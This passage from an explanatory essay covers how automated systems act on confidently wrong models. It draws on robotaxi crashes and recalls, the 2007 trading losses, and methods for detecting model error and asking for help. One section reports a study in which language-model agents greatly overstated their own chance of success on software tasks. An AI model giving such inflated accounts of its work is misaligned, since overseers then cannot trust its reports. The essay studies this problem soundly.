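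The label changed at least seven times in under five seconds. An engineer reading the log would take this as a sign of doubt and a reason to slow down, but the software had no rule to do so. It treated each new label as settled and started again from there, so it was wrong several times in a row rather than confidently keeping one wrong label.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because Uber and Volvo, the car's manufacturer, considered it incompatible with Uber's system. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident with that braking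 switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the company expressed regret and promised to "further prioritize safety".

### A collision from the wrong side

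In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle but had misclassified its own impact with her as a side collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

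The error mattered because a Cruise car chose what to do after a collision partly by where the impact was. According to a recall notice that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a stationary vehicle blocks traffic. But the woman was under the robotaxi, which dragged her about 6 metres towards the kerb at 12 km/h.

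Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors from Exponent's review. The woman was no longer in view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects. The software had also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Avoiding any one of these errors might have kept the car still.

According to the recall notice, the problem could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Such cases must be a tiny share of all collisions, so the car's reaction may have been right nearly every time. If the software computed any uncertainty about the type of impact, that did not stop the car from moving off.

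California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, one reason was that the regulator found the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the accident using reports that Cruise commissioned. The reports are detailed, but Cruise chose and paid the people who investigated it.

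### Requests for help in a power cut

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, lets its cars consult a human when they are unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

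Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a human to confirm its choice. This procedure had worked in smaller power outages. During a large one, the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

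The assumption about dark signals held up well but, judging by Waymo's account, the assumption that requests would arrive at a rate the staff could handle failed. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send one request every 100 minutes, independently. The staff then receive an average of ten requests a minute, and more than 25 in a minute only about once in 40 days. If a power cut makes 100 of the cars send a request in the same minute, the staff receive a number that would have a probability of about 5 in $10^{63}$ in a given minute if the requests were independent.

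According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis on the streets, and a system that treats each car as independent may have trouble clearing such a jam.

Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary. But fewer requests mean fewer checks at the rare junction where the four-way rule is wrong, such as one where a police officer is directing traffic. Waymo issued a recall about manually directed junctions in November 2026, after a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Presumably the software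 then stopped taking the officer's directions into account, much as Uber's software discarded the woman's movement when her label changed.

### Driving on past the school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

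The features had not caused this behaviour under the old prediction method, so this is the clearest example here of a sensible rule turning a false prediction into a harmful action. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions between September and November. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and had finished updating them by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

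On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

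In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo installed it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

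### Floods and closed lanes

Recognizing a possible danger helps only if the system then takes the right action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and went on, but a lower speed does not keep a car out of deep water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it has a final remedy, is keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

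NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into motorway roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco area drove between traffic cones into motorway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these incidents to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

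The cars run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake on the same day. Seven such entries are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones. Similarly, the agreement among 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee was no evidence that the forecasts were right.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed motorway driving. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's motorways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two new incidents, one in which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 and one in which another car tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended motorway service in other states too and announced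 a further recall for closed lanes, along with the one for directed junctions. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Incidents with buses continued after a fix, and so did incidents with roadworks. Each fix may have removed one cause of the error and left others. The January incident supports this, because the car did stop and the remote assistant made the error. Incidents can also increase as a fleet grows, even if each car's error rate falls.

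### A loss of 25 standard deviations

Robotaxi companies don't publish the probabilities their software assigns, but some financial models are simple enough for an outsider to calculate how unlikely a loss was under the model. In August 2007, several funds that traded by computer model lost heavily within a few days. David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times about "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

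Dowd, Cotter, Humphrey and Woods took this literally in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008). They assumed that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that many risk models use, and asked how long one would have to wait for such a loss. With 250 trading days a year, the expected wait for a loss of at least $k$ standard deviations is

$$\frac{1}{250\,P(Z>k)}\text{ years}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

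| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3 billion years |
| 25 | $1.3\times10^{135}$ years |

It is far more likely that the model was wrong than that Goldman Sachs was extraordinarily unlucky. Suppose a manager had put the chance that the model was badly wrong at one in a billion, and thought that, if it was, a loss of this size would occur on one day in 10,000. After a single such day, the odds that the model was badly wrong would be about $3\times10^{124}$ to one.

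A program that considers only normal distributions can't reach this conclusion, just as the robot with two false hazard figures could not reject both. It can only choose a wider normal distribution. If it had estimated the standard deviation from 1,000 ordinary days, adding the day of the loss would raise the estimate by about 27 per cent. The loss would still be almost 20 standard deviations, with a probability of about one in $10^{85}$.

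A distribution with heavier tails makes such losses much less improbable. Student's t distribution, which statisticians often use for data with many extremes, produces a loss of 25 standard deviations about once in 300 years when it has three degrees of freedom. But two on consecutive days would still take more than 20 million years if the days were independent, so the assumption of independence must have failed as well. Khandani and Lo suggested at the time that the losses had a common cause, as Waymo's requests for help did. In their account, many funds held similar positions, so when one sold in a hurry, prices moved against the others and forced them to sell too.

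Viniar may have been speaking loosely, or using a standard deviation calculated from an unusually quiet period. If the true standard deviation had since risen fivefold, a loss of 25 standard deviations by the old figure would be only five by the new one. But the model would still have been wrong, because it assumed the old figure applied.

A bell curve fits most trading days fairly well, which made it easy to trust. In August 2007, the risk model produced an absurd number with no indication that the model might be wrong, and someone had to recognise that the model was at fault.

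### Safety figures and missing denominators

Waymo's overall safety record looks good. The company claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives company figures of 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries. Such comparisons depend on finding human drivers who cover similar roads in similar conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) provides some independent support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

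These figures are compatible with serious failures in rare situations. Suppose a robotaxi crashes a tenth as often as a person on 99.9 per cent of its miles and ten times as often on the rest, while people crash equally often on both. Its overall rate is

$$0.999\times0.1+0.001\times10=0.11$$

times the human rate, or 89 per cent fewer crashes. Whether it is also safer in terms of harm depends on how severe the crashes are on the remaining 0.1 per cent.

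The recalls don't include how often the cars met such situations. The 19 violations in Austin would be a rate of one in 100 if the cars met 1,900 stopped buses, and one in 10,000 if they met 190,000. Comparing the cars with people would also require the rate at which human drivers pass stopped buses, which Waymo's safety board considered before it decided on the recall.

The cases that become public are not a random sample either. The bus in Austin carried cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without them would have far fewer violations to report. The first violation that Waymo traced to its August release led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Investigators look into serious injuries whatever the cause, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.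 But hardly anyone reports a false assumption that did no harm, or a strange situation that a car handled well. We therefore can't work out from the public cases how many accidents come from confident false predictions.

The causes of a single accident are also hard to separate. In Tempe, an attentive operator, the factory-fitted brakes or software that kept the woman's tracking history might each have saved her life. The NTSB put the operator first because her job was to catch the software's errors. An engineer trying to find out why the software made those errors would start with the labels it gave the woman.

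Many of the assumptions in these cases also came from engineers rather than from machine learning. Uber's engineers decided that the car should treat an "other" object as stationary and wait a second before braking hard, and Waymo's designed the features that keep a car from obstructing a bus. These choices are similar to building a simulator without ice, where the designers themselves leave out the rare case. The recall report on school buses describes a changed "method for predicting" other road users but doesn't specify whether a network had learned it.

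The reports on Waymo also describe what the cars did without giving the software's probabilities, so readers can tell that a car acted as if it were sure, but not how sure its software was. In the motorway incidents, even the kind of error is unclear. The cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks, which would be an error in their world model, or they may have recognised them and wrongly given priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo's June update changed both the recognition and the priorities, so it can't be used to work out which was at fault.

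## How an agent can notice that its model may not apply

Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian in Tempe, but it had no rule for treating those changes as a warning. An agent can compute several warning signals from its own predictions and data. Each signal misses some errors, and the designer still has to decide what the agent should do when one appears.

### Observations the model did not predict

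A predictive check compares what happened with the probabilities the model assigned. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives each crossing a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. Then 10,000 crossings have about a 1 per cent chance of including an accident and a one-in-20,000 chance of including two. A robot that has seen two accidents should therefore distrust its model even if it has no better one, which it couldn't conclude from Bayes' rule alone.

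A low probability for the observed data is not enough to show that a model is wrong, since any particular sequence of 10,000 coin tosses is extremely improbable. The check has to compare the model's log loss with the loss expected if the model were correct. For the robot's model, the expected loss is 0.000015 nats per crossing. If the true hazard is one in 1,000, the actual loss averages 0.014 nats, more than 900 times as much. But nearly all of that comes from accidents. Until the first accident, the log loss is lower than expected, so the check gives no warning before the robot has lost 5,000.

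A check can also miss a model's error by measuring the wrong quantity. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay on learners whose hypotheses are all false, describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the learner's estimate of the bias approaches one half, and counting heads reveals nothing wrong. Counting alternations would be enough to reject the model within 20 tosses, because a fair coin alternates for that long only about once in 500,000 attempts.

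The same problem occurs in learned world models. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three networks that predict the movements of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by varying the robot's actions and comparing the predicted effects on its speed with the real ones. The predictions were worse than assuming the actions had no effect. Yet the overall change in the networks' internal features pointed in nearly the right direction, so a check on all the features together would have found little wrong. Five networks of another design predicted the effects better, but still poorly.

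The designer also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. A check with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, run every second, produces about 86 false alarms a day even if the model is perfect. Uber added its one-second delay before braking because it feared false alarms.

### Ensembles that agree on a false prediction

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines their disagreement about the result of action $a$ in state $s$ as

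$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr\|^2$$

where $\hat f_m$ is the prediction of the $m$-th of $M$ models and $\mu$ is their average. Where there is plenty of training data, the models learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere their predictions can drift apart, so a large $u$ suggests that the data don't settle the answer.

Disagreement between models can reveal an error only if the models don't all share the assumption that causes it. In the earlier example, we fitted a straight line to $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1. If we fit five such lines, each to its own 1,000 random points on the curve, their predictions at $x=10$ will typically range from 9.7 to 9.9. The true value is 100, so the error is about 900 times the standard deviation of the predictions. All five models are straight lines, so their disagreement reflects only the uncertainty about which straight line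 fits best.

Neural networks are more flexible, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement within an ensemble of them doesn't measure lack of knowledge either. If training forces all the networks towards one answer, they may agree even though much remains unknown. If training leaves the answer open, their disagreement comes from their random starting weights. Ensembles in practice fall between these two extremes. In the paper's linear example, the ensemble misstates the variance by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $\tau$ is the prior's scale for them. Making the starting weights ten times smaller would therefore reduce the reported variance a hundredfold without adding any knowledge about the world.

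*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured overconfidence in a published world model for robots, whose ensemble members share part of one network. Training fully independent members roughly halved the overconfidence. But 100 steps ahead, the errors were still 5.2 times as large as the disagreement among members implied, and a range that should have contained the true value 68 per cent of the time did so only 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying the disagreement by a correction factor for each forecast length helped with the published model, but with a model that had not been trained on the test episodes, the corrected estimates were acceptable in only 17 of 36 cases.

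A signal on the wrong scale can still be useful if it is highest where the errors are largest. In one of Vakalis's experiments, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the simulated robot behaved much as it had in training, but 0.03 when it took random actions. Disagreement was therefore least informative in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot would need it most.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different problem in Dreamer, a widely used design that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states. Disagreement between the ensemble members was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations that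 were common in training, where the members agreed. These situations were often successful ones, and the model overestimated the rewards.

Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement there was high, so some decline was to be expected as the robot moved on. The growing error is more worrying. Their evidence for the drift is mostly visual, and they present it as an observation rather than a firm conclusion. In models that predict positions and speeds directly, errors tend to make long predictions unstable, which at least keeps the disagreement high.

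### Distance from the training data

An agent can also measure how far its situation is from those in its training data, usually by comparing a network's internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that this can fail because the network may have no feature that separates the new situation from the old ones. For example, a network that learned to predict safe crossings without using the temperature may represent ice and dry road almost identically.

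Even if the robot measures the right feature, variation in the others can hide a change in it. Suppose the robot describes each crossing by 100 independent features and calculates its squared distance from the average crossing, in standard deviations. On ordinary crossings the result is about 100, give or take 14. A temperature three standard deviations below normal adds only about 8, so an icy crossing looks ordinary. Fresh paint on the railings is harmless but might change dozens of camera features and set off an alarm. A test on temperature alone would work much better, but the designer would need to know in advance that temperature matters.

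Vakalis tested whether using distance could rank errors better than disagreement alone. An equal mix of the two did slightly better in the family of networks on which she developed it, but slightly worse in two other families. In those two, distance alone did much worse than either. In one, the correlation with error was 0.78 for disagreement, 0.76 for the mix and 0.52 for distance. In the other, the correlations were 0.42, 0.39 and 0.14.

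### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the model is right. The agent collects the model's errors on $n$ cases that were not used for training and sorts them by size. It then takes the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and reports every new prediction as a range of plus or minus that error. With 999 cases and $\alpha=0.01$, this is the 990th smallest. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the range contains the true value with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

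The guarantee holds on average across situations, not in each one. Suppose the robot stops in 4.5 to 5.5 metres on dry road but needs 40 metres on ice, and the bridge is icy on one crossing in 1,000. A predicted range of 4.5 to 5.5 metres is then right on 99.9 per cent of crossings, more than the method guarantees, even though it is wrong on every icy one.

Calibrating separately on ice would solve this, but someone has to think of ice as a separate category, and a 99 per cent range needs at least 99 icy cases, which means about 99,000 crossings. If the new case does not come from the same source as the calibration cases, the guarantee does not apply. For the line fitted between 0 and 1, the method's range at $x=10$ is about as narrow as the usual prediction interval and just as wrong.

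### Estimates by language-model agents

A language-model agent can be asked how likely it is to have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) did this for 100 software tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. After finishing the work, GPT estimated its chance of success at 73 per cent on average, but only 35 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Gemini estimated 77 per cent and succeeded in 22 per cent, while Claude estimated 61 per cent and succeeded in 27 per cent.

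Across all the methods tested, 62 per cent of the confidence estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher. Asking the reviewing agent to look for faults reduced its share from 72 to 45 per cent. Newer models may be better judges of their own work, and none of these tasks was chosen for being rare. But an agent this overconfident about ordinary programming is unlikely to ask for help often enough.

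### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An agent with a warning signal can use it to plan more cautiously. Two methods from 2020 did this for agents that learn from a fixed log and can't try actions for themselves. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is a measure of uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses disagreement to divide situations into known and unknown. In its plans, any step into the unknown ends the episode with a large loss. (The *Dual-Frontier* certificates subtract a similar allowance for error, but from the advantage of one policy over another.)

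Suppose a familiar road has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and a new bridge has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4. With $\lambda=1$, the penalized rewards are 7.5 for the road and 6 for the bridge, so the robot takes the road. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are 7.75 and 8, so it takes the bridge. If all the ensemble members predict a one-in-a-million hazard on the bridge, the uncertainty is almost zero and no reasonable $\lambda$ will keep the robot off it. Vakalis cites a 2022 study in which penalties based on disagreement did not consistently track the true error.

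Later methods also limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends each simulated sequence once the disagreement among five predictors passes a fixed threshold. The agent should then be able to plan further ahead as its model improves. But in a model like Dreamer, where disagreement can fall as errors grow, this rule could let the worst predictions continue.

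All these methods make the agent avoid unfamiliar situations, where it has the most to learn. Plan2Explore, which the survey *World Models* describes, instead rewards the agent for reaching states where its models disagree. This makes sense in a simulator, where accidents do no damage. A robot at a real bridge risks an accident if it crosses, but if it doesn't, it may never find out that the bridge is safe.

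### Choosing for the worst case

An agent can also plan with a set of models instead of one. If $C$ is a set of probability distributions it considers possible, it chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{p\in C}\;\mathbb E_p[r(a)]$$

which is the action with the best worst-case average. If the robot's set includes every hazard from one in a million to one in 1,000, crossing has a worst case of −4 and the robot stays at home. One bad model in the set is enough, whereas the Bayesian robot had to give the higher hazard a probability of at least 20 per cent.

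This caution can make an agent turn down a certain profit. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the rule to bets. Suppose an agent believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. It will pay at most 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and at most 40 for one that pays 100 if it doesn't. If each ticket costs 45 and the agent considers them separately, it will refuse both, although the pair costs 90 and is certain to pay 100.

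Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research, uses such sets as hypotheses, so that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the advantage with a story about two questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He expects to make 5 cents per bet. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only when he would have been right about both, and his average result is

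$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. For any bet she could make, her set of distributions contains one under which she loses on average, so she declines to bet.

Bob could notice the problem by running a predictive check. After 40 bets he will have won about ten on average, but his model gives a result that bad a probability of only about one in 900. By then he will have lost about $19. Ingrid loses nothing, but she would have missed a small profit on every bet if Omega had chosen questions at random.

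An agent that learns which set is correct still gets only a modest guarantee. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner's performance with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which it describes as an easier target than the best result in hindsight. If the true hypothesis only limits the hazard to at most one in 1,000, a robot that always stays at home meets this standard, even if the bridge is safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements worst-case planning for finite problems. Its hypotheses also include an offset, a number added to the expected payoff, which lets the agent account for what it would have gained in situations its observations have since ruled out.

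### Fear of a wrong model in economics

Economists have a less drastic version, in which the agent keeps one model $q$ but worries that it is slightly wrong. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, start from a rule by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent that gives an action the value

$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb E_p[u]+\frac1\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

where $u$ is the payoff. An imaginary opponent replaces $q$ with a worse distribution $p$ but pays a price for moving far from $q$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the lower the price and the more cautious the agent.

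In one of their examples, a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 0.583. With $\lambda=1$, the opponent lowers the probability of success to 0.462. Adding the penalty for that change brings the risky action's value to 0.584, so its advantage over the safe action shrinks from 0.117 to 0.001.

At the bridge, this rule accounts for the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose the robot's model puts the hazard at one in a million. With $\lambda=0.001$, crossing is worth +0.85 and the robot crosses. With $\lambda=0.002$, crossing is worth −9.9, because the robot now acts as if the hazard were one in 46. A modest allowance for error can therefore save a confidently wrong robot, but the right allowance is hard to choose, and $\lambda=0.002$ would also keep the robot off a bridge where one in a million was correct. The rule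 also can't help if the model gives accidents a probability of exactly zero, because the penalty for considering one is then infinite.

An agent's fear that its model is wrong could depend on how well the model has been predicting. Fudenberg and Mudekereza use the example of a central bank to explain why this can lead to cycles. The bank chooses between a fixed exchange rate, which is safe, and a floating one, which works better if the bank's model is right. After a bad forecast, the bank retreats to the fixed rate. A calm period follows, the model seems to work again and the bank returns to the floating rate. But the calm came from the fixed rate, so it was little evidence that the floating rate had become safer. In their theory, a strong enough preference for simple worst-case scenarios ends such cycles when there is one safe and one risky action.

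### Asking a mentor

A cautious agent has less need to avoid the unknown if it can ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that observes a situation $x_t$ at each step and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. If $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding one at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the agent's overall chance of survival is

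$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. In most learning theory, the goal is only that the average loss per step approach zero, which allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to survive, so they require the total gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's to approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. They want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero too.

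In general this is impossible. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help once in each of 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and guesses wrong at about 450,000 steps. If each mistake carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent survives with a probability of about one in 77,000, although the mentor would never have had an accident. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but slower than $T$, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero.

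The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition limits the VC dimension of the set of policies the mentor might be following. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every combination of answers. Policies of the form "cross if the temperature is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of one, because no such policy crosses at −5 degrees and stays at home at +5. New situations must also not be concentrated too heavily in small regions. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the proof needs a stricter condition that limits the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for threshold policies.

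### The familiarity test

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the method. The agent asks for help at random times and uses the answers to learn which policy the mentor is probably following. At every step, this policy proposes an action. The agent then compares the current situation with the unfamiliar ones in which it previously asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the nearest of these is more than a threshold distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks for help and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

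The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one. If situations can be described by a single number, then over $T$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as $T^{1/4}$, and the threshold makes the extra risk from each mistake shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. The total extra risk therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, while the number of questions grows as $T^{3/4}$.

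With $n$ numbers instead of one, the bound on the number of questions becomes about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 1 per cent of the steps after 100 million steps for $n=1$ and after $10^{44}$ for $n=10$. An agent might need far fewer questions than the bound allows, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with existing data, so that the agent doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

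The later paper also covers agents meant to achieve a goal as well as survive. An untried action might lead to a permanently good state or a permanently bad one, and the agent can't know which without help. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about $T$ times the extra risk of catastrophe. For $n=1$ this shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, which an agent could eventually ask about one by one.

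### What the mentor and the distance must provide

The mentor needn't be perfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent acts. Waymo's cars have received wrong help, as with the school bus in Austin, and late help, as in the San Francisco power cut.

The assumption about similarity is harder to satisfy. If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ was safe, it must be nearly as safe in a similar situation $x$:

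$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ limits how quickly the risk can change. On the bridge, the risk may jump between +0.1 and −0.1 degrees, so two readings that look almost the same can require different actions. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly above 3 mm. Their answer is that a good description of the situations would place the two cases far apart.

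The agent doesn't need to know that description or $L$, but it does need accurate distances under that description. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which nobody has. The theory shows that an agent can learn safely from limited help if it can recognise unfamiliar situations. It doesn't solve the problem of recognising them, and the distance tests above often fail to do so.

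### Warnings before the harm

These signals can prevent the first accident only if the agent can observe some sign of the danger beforehand. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 1 per cent of crossings on a sound bridge and 3 per cent on a dangerous one. If the robot raises the alarm after seven slips in 300 crossings, it will detect the dangerous bridge 79 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on a sound one 3 per cent of the time. If each crossing of the dangerous bridge carries a one in 1,000 risk of an accident, the chance of an accident during those 300 crossings is 26 per cent, so the warning will often come first.

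If the two bridges produce exactly the same observations until the first accident, any rule based on those observations will raise the alarm equally often on both. A rule that stopped the robot on 99 per cent of dangerous bridges would also stop it on 99 per cent of sound ones. More computing power or a larger ensemble would not change this.

One signal can miss a failure that another would catch. Disagreement gave no warning when the weather model trained without strong storms got Hurricane Lee wrong. But any storm pressure below 988 hPa was lower than every tropical pressure in that model's training data, and a simple range check would have detected this.

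When an agent can't detect any sign of a rare danger, it has to learn about the danger from another source. Another robot may already have had an accident, outside evaluators may have tested the model on ice, or an engineer may know that a particular bridge freezes in winter.

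## Searching for rare failures and estimating their frequency

The simplest way to look for rare accidents is to run the system many times and count them. But if the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 per run, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of recording none, so evaluators need to know how strong the evidence from an accident-free test is.

If each trial fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5 per cent when

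$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. After 1,000 safe crossings this limit is 0.3 per cent, three times the true hazard. To show that the hazard is below one in 5,000, the rate at which the robot breaks even, they would need about 15,000 safe crossings.

### Hundreds of millions of test miles

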